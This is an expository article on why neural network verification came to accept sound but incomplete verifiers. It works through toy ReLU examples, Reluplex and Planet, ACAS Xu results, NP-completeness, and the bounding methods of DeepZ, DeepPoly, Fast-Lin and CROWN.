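# Why neural network verification came to accept sound but incomplete verifiers

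## What a verifier can answer: proved, violated or unknown

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a required property of the outputs, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. Testing cannot do this, because even a small neighbourhood of one photograph contains far more points than a test suite could run through. Researchers have been writing verifiers since about 2010. The best-known one of 2017, Reluplex, aimed to end every query with either a proof or a counterexample, meaning a specific input in the set on which the network violates the property. Within about two years, many people were using tools that could also stop and report "unknown". Whether this was a step backwards depends on what each answer guarantees.

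### Networks and queries

Most of this work concerns feedforward ReLU networks. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to every entry. Each entry of a layer is a neuron. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would reduce to a single affine formula (constants times the inputs, plus a constant), and few people would need a verifier for it.

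What should one prove about such a thing? Full correctness is out of reach for most networks, as Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out, because nobody can write down mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. So people verify narrower properties, and the one they have studied most is local robustness. Take an input x₀ and allow every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if every allowed input gets the same predicted class as x₀. (Other measures of distance work too. This one makes the allowed set a box, which is convenient.)

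A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. It is robust on the box if, for every rival class, the rival's score minus the original class's score stays below zero everywhere in the box. With ten classes, there are nine such differences. Subtraction is affine, so a final layer added to the network can compute them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) does this with the sign reversed. Every query is then to decide whether the maximum of an output expression g over an input set X stays below some threshold c.

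The two definite answers need different evidence. A single input with g(x) above c refutes the property, even if a heuristic found it, because the value of g at any point in the set is a lower bound on the maximum. Proving the property requires a guaranteed upper bound on the maximum that is no larger than c. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) frames verification as this kind of optimisation problem, with a minimum in place of the maximum.

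### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes this as always being able to trust the "yes". A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it answers every query with a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" even when the property is true, but its "proved" answers are still meant to be reliable.

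*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) formally defines a sound analyser, which returns one of three results. "Verified" implies that the property holds on every input in the set, and "Counterexample" implies that some input in the set violates it. The definition attaches no implication to "Unknown", because the property may be either true or false when the analyser returns that result.

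Authors do not agree on the word "complete". Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. Liu and colleagues use roughly this definition in the introduction to their survey, but later use a stricter one, under which the solver must never return "unknown" and must be right when it returns "violated". Under the weaker definition, a program that answers "true" to everything is complete. If a verifier is also sound and always halts, the difference mostly disappears, because the verifier proves every true property and any property it fails to prove must be false. It may still not provide a counterexample, which an engineer would want when repairing the network.

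*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) defines "unsound" and "incomplete" differently from some other papers. It calls a method "unsound" if the method can only show that some false properties are false, and "incomplete" if it can only show that some true properties are true. A search for counterexamples is "unsound" in this sense, even though every counterexample it returns is genuine.

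### Four outcomes that people mix up

A violation is an input for which the network's output breaks the property. Anyone can run the network on that input and check the output, without having to trust the verifier.

An "unknown" means the method finished, but its evidence was too weak to show whether the property holds. Running the same method again usually gives the same result.

A timeout is different because the method had not finished. If the verifier is complete, more time would settle the query, but the timeout alone doesn't show how much more. Liu and colleagues list termination as a requirement separate from soundness and completeness for a related reason, which is that a procedure may never return an answer even if any answer it did return would be correct.

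An attack searches for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradients toward inputs that raise g. If it finds none, the network may be robust, or the search may have missed a counterexample. Szász and colleagues note that an attack programmed to answer "true" whenever it fails would count as complete under their definition, because it would always answer "true" when no counterexample exists. It would not be sound, because it would also answer "true" when it missed one.

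Some of the confusion comes from the labels that tools print. Many verifiers compute a set that is certain to contain all the network's outputs but may be too large, then check whether it fits inside the permitted region. Liu and colleagues warn that such a solver may return "violated" only because the oversized set extends outside the region, even though the property holds. Urban (2020), in course slides titled *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, calls this an "alarm". Either result is equivalent to "unknown" unless it comes with an input that violates the property.

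### A network small enough to do by hand

Two hidden neurons are enough to see all of this happen. Let

h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), for x between −1 and 1.

When x is zero or negative, both ReLUs output zero and h(x) = 0. When x is positive, h(x) = x − 2x = −x, which is below zero. The true maximum of h is therefore 0, and its minimum is −1, at x = 1. Now consider three properties:

- A: h(x) is at most 0.75 for every x in the set. This is true.
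- B: h(x) is at most 0.25 for every x in the set. This is also true.
- C: h(x) is at most −0.5 for every x in the set. This is false, since h(0) = 0. In fact every x below 0.5 violates it, which is three quarters of the interval.

The simplest sound method is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the computation with a range. The input x lies in [−1, 1], so the two neurons receive values in [−1, 1] and [−2, 2]. Both neurons are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive, so each ReLU may output zero or pass its input on. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives [0, 1] and [0, 2]. The upper bound on the difference is the top of the first range minus the bottom of the second, 1 − 0 = 1, and the lower bound is the bottom of the first minus the top of the second, 0 − 2 = −2. Interval arithmetic therefore places h(x) in [−2, 1], while the true range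 is [−1, 0].

| Property | In truth | Guaranteed upper bound on h | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: h ≤ 0.75 | true | 1 | unknown |
| B: h ≤ 0.25 | true | 1 | unknown |
| C: h ≤ −0.5 | false | 1 | unknown |

The upper bound of 1 is correct and would prove any property with a threshold of 1 or more, but it is too high to prove any of these three. The lower bound of −2 does not help either. If it were above a threshold, every input would violate that property, but it is below all three. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) classes interval arithmetic as incomplete and calls bounds inconclusive when they fall on both sides of zero. Here the quantity to compare with zero is the threshold minus h(x). Its bounds are [−0.25, 2.75] for A, [−0.75, 2.25] for B and [−1.5, 1.5] for C, so all three are inconclusive.

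B is true and C is false, and they get the same answer. That is the cost of incompleteness in miniature.

The error arises only in the last step. Every range before it was exact, since the first neuron takes all values from 0 to 1 and the second all values from 0 to 2. But for h to reach 1, the first neuron would have to output 1, which needs x = 1, while the second outputs 0, which needs x ≤ 0, and no x satisfies both. Interval arithmetic tracks each neuron's range but ignores that the neurons share an input. Linear bounds keep some of this connection and can lower the upper bound on h from 1 to 0.5, which is enough to settle A but not B. Splitting the interval at x = 0 settles all three.

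A verifier can fail to prove a true property even when no neuron is unstable. Urban works through a small classifier with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, on which every ReLU receives a non-negative value and passes it on unchanged, so the network is affine on this input set. Interval arithmetic still puts the two class scores in [0, 10] and [−4, 4], which overlap, so these ranges don't establish which class wins. When Urban keeps each value as a formula in the inputs, the ranges shrink to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves that the first class always wins.

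The "unknown" for C is easy to remove. Evaluating the network at x = 0 shows that the maximum of h is at least 0, which refutes any threshold below 0. Interval arithmetic shows that the maximum is at most 1, which proves any threshold of 1 or more. A tool that runs even a crude attack before it reports will therefore refute C and answer "unknown" only for A and B, whose thresholds are at least 0 but below 1. In a large network, an input that violates the property may be very hard to find, so a failed attack makes the property more plausible but does not prove it.

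### Why program analysts already lived with this

People who verify ordinary software were already familiar with this. Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. It replaces a program's exact behaviour with a simpler description that covers all of it and possibly more, and does the proof on that description. If the description satisfies the specification, so does the program; otherwise the tool raises an alarm, which may be false. Interval analysis is one of the oldest instances of this method.

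*Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2008) explains that program proofs are undecidable, so every automatic tool must fail on some programs for any non-trivial property. The designer can choose how the tool fails. It may run forever, it may be unsound, as debugging tools are because they leave out some executions, or it may be sound but incomplete and raise false alarms. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes the same choice for network verifiers. It reports that the early ones gave up on finishing in reasonable time, and that later ones, facing larger networks, commonly gave up completeness.

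How tolerable false alarms are depends largely on what happens to the properties left unproved. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report on flight control software for Dassault's Falcon business jets, where engineers had to establish a few hundred assertions, most of them about values staying in range. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent. The engineers passed the unknowns to deductive provers, which take more work to use, and these proved the rest.

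### Why a false "proved" is worse

Suppose a faulty verifier had reported C as proved. C fails on three quarters of its inputs, so ten random tests would all miss the fault only about once in a million tries. But a team that trusted the result would consider the obligation closed and skip those tests, along with other checks that might have caught the error. An "unknown" leaves the obligation open, so somebody still has to run tests, try a stronger method or change the network.

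Moy and Ledinot describe how proofs replaced some of the unit testing for parts of the software on the Airbus A380, A350 and A400M. The current rules for doing this are in RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), usually cited as DO-333, which extends the main standard for airborne software. Under these rules, a method counts as formal analysis only if it is sound, and a sound analysis "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". This wording is quoted in *Relation to safety standards* by AbsInt, which sells analysis tools to the aviation industry.

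*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, set out the drafting group's proposal in 2010. Under it, applicants must show that their notation has a precise mathematical meaning, justify the soundness of each method rather than just assert it, and describe and justify every assumption behind each analysis. For a neural network, one of those assumptions would be that the deployed code computes the same function as the real-number formula the verifier examined. Floating-point arithmetic puts that assumption in doubt.

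These conditions do not include completeness, in the sense of always reaching an answer. In the aviation documents, "completeness" mostly means that no requirement is missing. Brown and colleagues accept that a model checker may be unable to decide a property when the model is too complex for it. The preference for soundness is clearest in the treatment of extraneous code, meaning code that no requirement calls for. According to Moy and Ledinot, any tool that detected such code without many false alarms would have to be unsound. DO-178C does not allow unsound tools, so human reviewers look for extraneous code instead.

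RTCA wrote these rules for conventional software, so they apply to neural networks only by analogy. They are also only a minimum requirement, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. The analogy with program analysis fails on decidability, because Cousot's argument from undecidability does not apply to a feedforward ReLU network, which has no loops. Each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns of behaviour, as Meng and colleagues count them, and within each pattern the network is affine. For h there are four possible patterns by this count, and two of them cover the whole interval. A program can therefore always find an exact answer in a finite number of steps. Program analysts had to accept "unknown", but for people building network verifiers, whether to accept it depended on how long the exact answer would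 take.

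## Exact answers as the goal, 2010 to 2017

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented one of the first neural network verifiers, which was approximate. The survey *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats their paper as the start of the field. Their networks used sigmoid neurons, whose activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve instead of the two straight pieces of a ReLU. According to Katz's lecture slides, *Verification of ML* (2018), they cut each neuron's input range into segments and kept only a lower and an upper limit on the curve for each segment. The resulting abstract network can produce every output the real one can, and some it can't. They then used a solver called HySAT to search the abstract network for unsafe outputs, defined as those outside a stated range.

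Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, explains how that paper's verifier handled its results. As in abstract interpretation, finding no unsafe output proved the network safe, but an unsafe output could be a false alarm. If the real network handled the input safely, the counterexample was spurious, and the verifier refined the approximation and tried again. The loop stops only at a proof or a genuine counterexample, so it aims at an exact answer, but each pass is sound and incomplete. The loop may also run forever, because if the network's highest output is exactly at the limit, an approximation with any slack will always exceed it. This verifier was therefore using incomplete reasoning seven years before Reluplex.

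Pulina and Tacchella's test case was a network that predicted where the tip of a six-jointed robot arm would end up. It had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples. They also added the spurious counterexamples to the training data, and the retrained network's outputs stayed closer to the safe range. Kuper was unimpressed by the property, since an engineer could clamp the output to that range.

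Later authors disagree about how large a network the method could handle, though all their figures are tiny. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, mentions 6 nodes, Katz's slides give 10 neurons, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, allow up to 20 hidden nodes. Pulina and Tacchella also tried general-purpose SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a formula mixing logic with, say, linear inequalities has a solution. The solver looks for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, and if none exists, the property is proved. In *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (2011), Pulina and Tacchella found these formulas hard for the best solvers of the day. Ehlers reports that another group extended a state-of-the-art solver and still struggled with 26 nodes.

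### What the Reluplex team objected to

Katz and colleagues faulted earlier work on ReLU networks for "significant simplifying assumptions". Their main example was a 2016 method by Bastani and others, which searches for misclassified inputs in a region so small that no ReLU changes state within it. The network is affine there, so linear programming is enough, but finding no misclassified inputs tells us only about that region. This is what Katz and colleagues meant by verifying "only an approximation of the desired property". They made a similar criticism of a method by Huang and others, which replaces the continuous neighbourhood with a finite set of points, so its proofs hold only if no input between those points is misclassified.

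Both shortcuts leave inputs out, so a proof that relies on them can miss a violation. Pulina and Tacchella's approximation instead includes behaviour the network doesn't have, and Katz and colleagues criticised that method for failing to scale. Their objection to approximation applies to proofs that don't cover every input, not to a sound tool that sometimes answers "unknown".

### How Reluplex works

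Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts from a trial assignment, here all zeros, which satisfies the equations but may put some variables outside their permitted ranges. It then moves variables back into range while keeping the equations true. If a variable is out of range and no other variable can change within its own range to move it back, the system has no solution.

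A ReLU network fits this format except for the ReLUs. One can write each ReLU as an either-or, but then a solver may have to work through 2ⁿ linear problems for n neurons. Katz and colleagues instead give each ReLU a pair of variables, one for the value it receives and one for the value it passes on, and let the two disagree for a while. The solver then works as follows:

1. It moves any out-of-range variables back into range with ordinary simplex steps.
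2. Once everything is in range, it looks for a pair that violates output = max(0, input) and changes one of the two values to match the other. This may push other variables out of range, which sends it back to step 1.
3. If it has had to repair the same pair five times, it splits the problem into two copies, one where the neuron's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero.
4. If every variable is in range and every pair agrees, the assignment is a counterexample. If every copy turns out to have no solution, the property holds.

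The number five is simply what worked well in their experiments.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this on a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. The output starts at 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also sets the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU, so the solver raises the input to 0.5. This forces x to 0.5 and the second neuron's input to −0.5. The second neuron's output is already 0, as it should be, so the search ends with x = 0.5 and no splits.

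When no counterexample exists, each repair can make another one necessary. For the earlier network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), property B says that h never exceeds 0.25, so the solver looks for an x with h(x) of at least 0.25. Setting the first neuron's output to 0.25 forces x up to 0.25, but then the second neuron should output 0.5, which lowers h to −0.25. Raising the first neuron's output to 0.75 brings h back to 0.25 but forces x up to 0.75, and now the second neuron should output 1.5. Eventually the solver splits on the first neuron, which gives h(x) = 0 when x ≤ 0 and h(x) = −x when x ≥ 0. Neither case can reach 0.25, so B holds.

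The completeness proof uses the crudest possible strategy. Split on every ReLU whose state is still open, and each remaining problem is purely linear, so simplex is certain to settle it. Splitting only after repeated repairs keeps this guarantee, because the solver can repair each pair only a limited number of times before it has to split. (The proof covers the algorithm. The program itself used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues did not claim guaranteed soundness for it.)

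Two additions made the method much faster. During the search, the solver uses the equations to tighten the range of each variable, and a ReLU whose input range no longer straddles zero needs no split. The solver also identifies which earlier split caused a contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, the solver can undo the last three at once.

### Why some queries have to be slow

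Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly, but a method that always settled the question in time polynomial in the size of the query would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast general method.

Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard member of that family. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to make every clause true at once. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can imitate the formula:

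- "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z). This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- For the whole formula, add up the outputs of its m clauses and ask whether the total can equal m.

A network's inputs can be fractions, and setting every variable to one half makes every clause come out as 1, whatever the formula. The construction therefore needs an extra piece that forces each input to 0 or 1, but the piece in the 2017 paper fails to do this. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε and requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that x = 2ε gives 0, which passes the test. Every other x between 0 and 1 passes too. Their replacement is ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance of x from one half. Requiring it to equal one half leaves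 only 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof. Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess an input and run the network on it, but they did not limit how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU, which leaves a linear program solvable in polynomial time, and the theorem still holds with both repairs.

The NP-completeness result concerns the worst case over all networks and properties, so it does not establish that any particular network is hard to verify. Katz and colleagues expected bad worst cases but noted that solvers for other NP-complete problems often perform reasonably well. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is still NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and one output. However, it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Bounds that fix the state of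 a neuron therefore reduce the number of ReLUs that contribute to the difficulty.

The theorem also suggests that incompleteness is not just a result of poor engineering. Unless P = NP, any verifier that always finishes in polynomial time and never gives a wrong answer must leave some queries unsettled.

### Planet, an exact solver built on a relaxation

Ehlers published a second exact solver, Planet, in the same year. Planet uses a SAT solver (a program for pure true-or-false problems) to choose the state of each ReLU, and linear programming to check whether the choices made so far could still lead to a counterexample. The linear program also has to say something about the ReLUs whose state is still open. Suppose the input c of such a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Ehlers then requires its output d to satisfy

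d ≥ 0, d ≥ c, and d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l).

These three conditions describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over that range. The triangle is a relaxation because it contains every true input-output pair along with many false ones. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the SAT solver can discard every way of completing its current choices. According to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's.

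On h, the triangles again give an upper bound of 0.5, which is too high to prove B. Planet can tighten this bound by adding the violation it is looking for to the constraints. For B, that violation is h(x) ≥ 0.25, which confines x to between −1/2 and 1/6. New triangles drawn over that shorter range lower the upper bound on h to 1/8, which is below 0.25 and so proves B without splitting. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* runs Planet on a different toy network, where the refined bounds also finish the proof before the search starts.

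Ehlers tested how much the relaxation contributed. On 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions, he compared Planet with the SMT solver Yices and the commercial optimiser Gurobi. Both were too slow to be practical until he gave them Planet's relaxation as extra constraints. With it, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was slightly faster in most cases. Much of Planet's speed therefore came from the relaxation, which another solver could also use.

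Planet also had limits. Ehlers trained a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes and used Planet to check whether noise could make it classify a particular "3" as a "4". When each pixel could change by up to 8 percent and those near the border could not change at all, Planet proved in under two minutes that this was impossible. At 12 percent, it ran for four hours without producing an answer.

### What exact answers bought

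Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers were exploring replacing it with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and uses the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft to score five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. The lowest score marks the best advice. Earlier certification work had relied on testing, including 1.5 million simulated encounters.

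A first comparison used eight simple queries that all had solutions, with a four-hour limit. Two of the four SMT solvers solved none and the other two solved two each. Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The team then turned to ten properties that mattered for the aircraft. These are some of the results:

| Property | Result | Networks | Total time (seconds) |
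|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | proved | 41 | 394,517 |
| 1 | timeout | 4 | – |
| 2: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | violated | 35 | 82,419 |
| 2 | proved | 1 | 463 |
| 3: with an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | proved | 42 | 28,156 |
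| 6: for an intruder far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | proved | 1 | 180,288 |
| 7: with large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | timeout | 1 | – |
| 8: with large vertical separation and previous advice "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated | 1 | 40,102 |

Reluplex ran on 171 pairs of a property and a network, covering all ten properties. It proved that the property held in 130 pairs, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on 5.

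The counterexample to property 8 was an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network to fix this. The 35 violations of property 2 came from the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable. The exact answers showed that property 2 was badly chosen, whereas an "unknown" would have left people guessing whether the network, the property or the verifier was at fault.

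Exact answers can also be used to measure how robust a network is. At one of five test inputs, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.025 in each coordinate alters the advice, and it found a change within 0.05 that does. The robustness radius therefore lies between those two values, and further queries could narrow the gap as far as one likes. A sound incomplete verifier on its own gives only a lower bound on the radius, while an attack gives only an upper bound.

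Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy behind property 8, so finding it did not require an exact solver. Kuper (2017), whose group at Intel was sponsoring the Reluplex team, concedes in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* that fast methods for finding misclassified inputs already existed, and sees the solver's main purpose as proving that there are none. An incomplete verifier combined with an attack can return both proofs and counterexamples, but it cannot guarantee that every query will end in one or the other, given enough time. That guarantee is the strongest argument for exact methods, though its value depends on how long the solver takes.

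### What they cost

The 41 proofs of property 1 took 394,517 seconds in total, or more than four and a half days, which averages about 2.7 hours per network of 300 neurons. Property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Reluplex never resolved property 7, which covers almost the whole range of possible inputs. Katz's slides say that complete methods "always succeed", which is true given unlimited time. For an engineer with a deadline, these five timeouts were no more informative than five answers of "unknown" and took longer to get.

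In the robustness queries, Reluplex's running time could rise steeply with the radius. At one test input, it needed 6 seconds to prove robustness within a radius of 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 at 0.05, 4,344 at 0.075 and 14,560 at 0.1, which is more than 2,000 times as long as at 0.01. The time rises partly because a larger neighbourhood usually leaves more neurons unstable, so there are more cases to consider. The growth varies a lot between inputs, and another test point took only 863 seconds at 0.1.

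These queries concern one neighbourhood at a time. Katz and colleagues also defined global robustness, which they could prove only for small networks. It compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs, which doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region.

### An early hint about bounds

Even the slow runs visited only a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. For property 3, as Kuper points out, the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22 across the networks, and 2²² is only about four million. Reluplex actually made only 52,080 splits for that property, or about 1,240 per network.

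Katz and colleagues credit much of this to bound tightening. They often saw that after the solver split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds fixed all the others. The same happens on a small scale in h, where choosing one neuron's state decides the other's. This also fits Gurobi's results in their first comparison, where, according to its logs, it was quick whenever it could answer without splitting and timed out whenever it had to split.

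This suggests that a verifier that computed only bounds, with no search, might prove a useful share of properties on networks far too large for Reluplex. It does not show that bounds alone would have proved the ACAS Xu properties, because splitting on ten percent of 300 neurons still means a search 30 splits deep, and some of the properties needed chains of 50 or more. There was clear demand for a tool that could handle larger networks. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, wrote that the state of the art was still "limited to small systems". In slides from that year, Katz gave a rule of thumb that complete techniques could handle hundreds to thousands of neurons and incomplete ones thousands to tens of thousands, though he warned that comparisons are very difficult. The networks that did well at recognising photographs had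 dozens of layers with thousands of neurons in each.

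## Cheap bounds reach larger networks, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, two groups of researchers built verifiers that computed bounds without search. One group came from program analysis, mostly at ETH Zurich, and produced AI2 and DeepZ in 2018 and DeepPoly in January 2019. The other came from machine learning and produced Fast-Lin and CROWN, both in 2018. Their methods soon converged. DeepZ and Fast-Lin have the same precision on feedforward ReLU networks, and DeepPoly and CROWN use almost the same linear bounds for each neuron. The groups differed more in how they treated queries their verifiers could not settle.

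### Why each group gave up exactness

In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues considered a picture of an 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each get brighter. In 64-bit arithmetic, this allows more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible pictures, far too many to test. Solvers such as Reluplex did not scale to larger networks, and no existing sound tool handled convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image and were a very common choice for photographs. Gehr and colleagues instead used abstract interpretation and accepted its usual drawback, that the analysis is "sound, but may be imprecise".

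Singh, Gehr and colleagues wrote in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, the DeepZ paper, that incomplete verifiers "can produce false positives but they scale better than complete verifiers". A false positive here is a true property that the tool fails to prove. Program analysts were familiar with such failures and with the remedy of trying a more precise abstraction. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain how DeepPoly would handle a small two-class example. It tries to prove that one class always wins, then tries the other, and if both attempts fail it is "unable to prove the property".

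The machine-learning researchers Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wanted to measure the smallest change to an image that alters its class. Exact solvers could do this only for very small networks, so their paper *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, which introduced Fast-Lin, instead computed a certified radius, a distance within which no change can alter the class. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in the CROWN paper, *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, called this a "computationally feasible alternative". Every run produces some radius, even if it is tiny, so no run ends in "unknown".

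The search for a radius still produces unknowns, but it treats them as "no". Both tools compute bounds for a trial value of ε, then raise ε if the bounds prove robustness and lower it if they don't. On a two-layer digit classifier with 20 neurons per layer, Fast-Lin certified an average radius of 0.031, while the true average, computed with Reluplex, was 0.078. (Both figures are for changes that make the classifier mistake an image for one randomly chosen other digit.) For a typical image, a yes-or-no query at 0.05 would return "unknown" although the property is true. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, accepted the same kind of error in a method built mainly for training. Their method flags every adversarial example in a test set but may also flag harmless inputs.

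DeepZ and DeepPoly round every bound outward so that it still holds in floating-point arithmetic. Singh and colleagues criticise Fast-Lin for not doing this.

### Zonotopes keep track of shared inputs

AI2 and DeepZ use zonotopes to keep some of the information about shared inputs that interval arithmetic discards. A zonotope writes each value as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols, each of which can be anything from −1 to 1, and different values can use the same symbol. Gehr and colleagues give this example with two inputs:

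x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂

x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃

Here x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. Because ε₁ appears in both, they tend to rise and fall together. If a layer computes 2x₁ − x₂, substituting the two formulas gives 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic uses only the two ranges and gives −3 to 3. Only the zonotope can therefore prove that the result is at least −2.

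The zonotope loses no precision in this step, because multiplying such formulas by constants and adding them always gives another formula of the same kind. The same holds for every affine layer, including convolutions.

ReLUs are harder. A stable neuron either leaves the formula unchanged or makes it zero, but an unstable one puts a bend in the true set of outputs, which a zonotope cannot represent. AI2 cuts the zonotope in two where the neuron's input is zero, sets the neuron's value to zero in the negative part, and wraps both parts in a single new zonotope. Both the cut and the wrapping can add points that the network never produces. AI2 can also keep up to a chosen number of zonotopes separate, which adds fewer false points but takes longer.

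DeepZ replaces all this with a formula. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the output becomes

λz + μ + μ·ε_new, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

This is a band between two parallel lines of slope λ, and it contains the whole graph of the ReLU between l and u. Singh and colleagues prove that no other slope gives a band with a smaller area. The new symbol ε_new stands for the error. Each unstable neuron adds one such symbol, so DeepZ slows down as the radius grows and more neurons become unstable.

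For the earlier network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), with x between −1 and 1, the input x can serve as a noise symbol itself. DeepZ's formula gives

ReLU(x) → x/2 + 1/4 + ε₁/4

ReLU(2x) → x + 1/2 + ε₂/2

h(x) → −x/2 − 1/4 + ε₁/4 − ε₂/2

The last line ranges from −1.5 to 1. Interval arithmetic gave −2 to 1, so only the lower bound has improved. The zonotope reaches 1 when x = −1, ε₁ = 1 and ε₂ = −1, where its value for ReLU(2x) is −1. A ReLU cannot output a negative number, but the zonotope includes this value because the band extends below zero on the left.

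### Two lines around each ReLU

Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly put each unstable ReLU between two lines:

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a between 0 and 1.

The upper line is the same as in Planet's relaxation. The lower line is valid because az is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

Planet's triangle is tighter because it requires the output to be at least 0 and at least z. DeepPoly deliberately keeps only one lower line. Singh and colleagues point out that if a later neuron sums p such ReLUs with positive weights, having two lower lines to choose from for each ReLU would give that neuron 2ᵖ lower bounds, and the number of bounds would grow enormously after a few layers.

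The tools use different values for the slope *a*. Fast-Lin uses u/(u − l), which makes the lines parallel and gives the same band as DeepZ. CROWN and DeepPoly use whichever of 0 or 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines, which is 1 when the neuron's range is mostly positive and 0 when it is mostly negative.

To bound h from above, one needs the upper line for ReLU(x) and, because of the minus sign, the lower line for ReLU(2x). With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2. The lower line for ReLU(2x) is 2ax. So

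h(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2ax = 1/2 + (1/2 − 2a)x.

Over the interval from −1 to 1, the right-hand side is at most 1/2 + |1/2 − 2a|. The choice of a therefore decides what the verifier can prove:

| Slope a | Rule that picks it | Upper bound on h | A: h ≤ 0.75 | B: h ≤ 0.25 | C: h ≤ −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | DeepPoly | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 1/4 | none of these tools | 1/2 | proved | unknown | unknown |
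| 1/2 | Fast-Lin | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 1 | CROWN | 2 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

ReLU(2x) receives values between −2 and 2, so slopes of 0 and 1 for the lower line give relaxations of equal area. DeepPoly breaks the tie with 0 and CROWN with 1. CROWN's choice gives an upper bound of 2, which is worse than plain interval arithmetic, but also a lower bound of −1 on h, which is exact. The area rule is applied to each neuron separately, without accounting for how the rest of the network uses its output, so it can be very good for one bound and poor for another.

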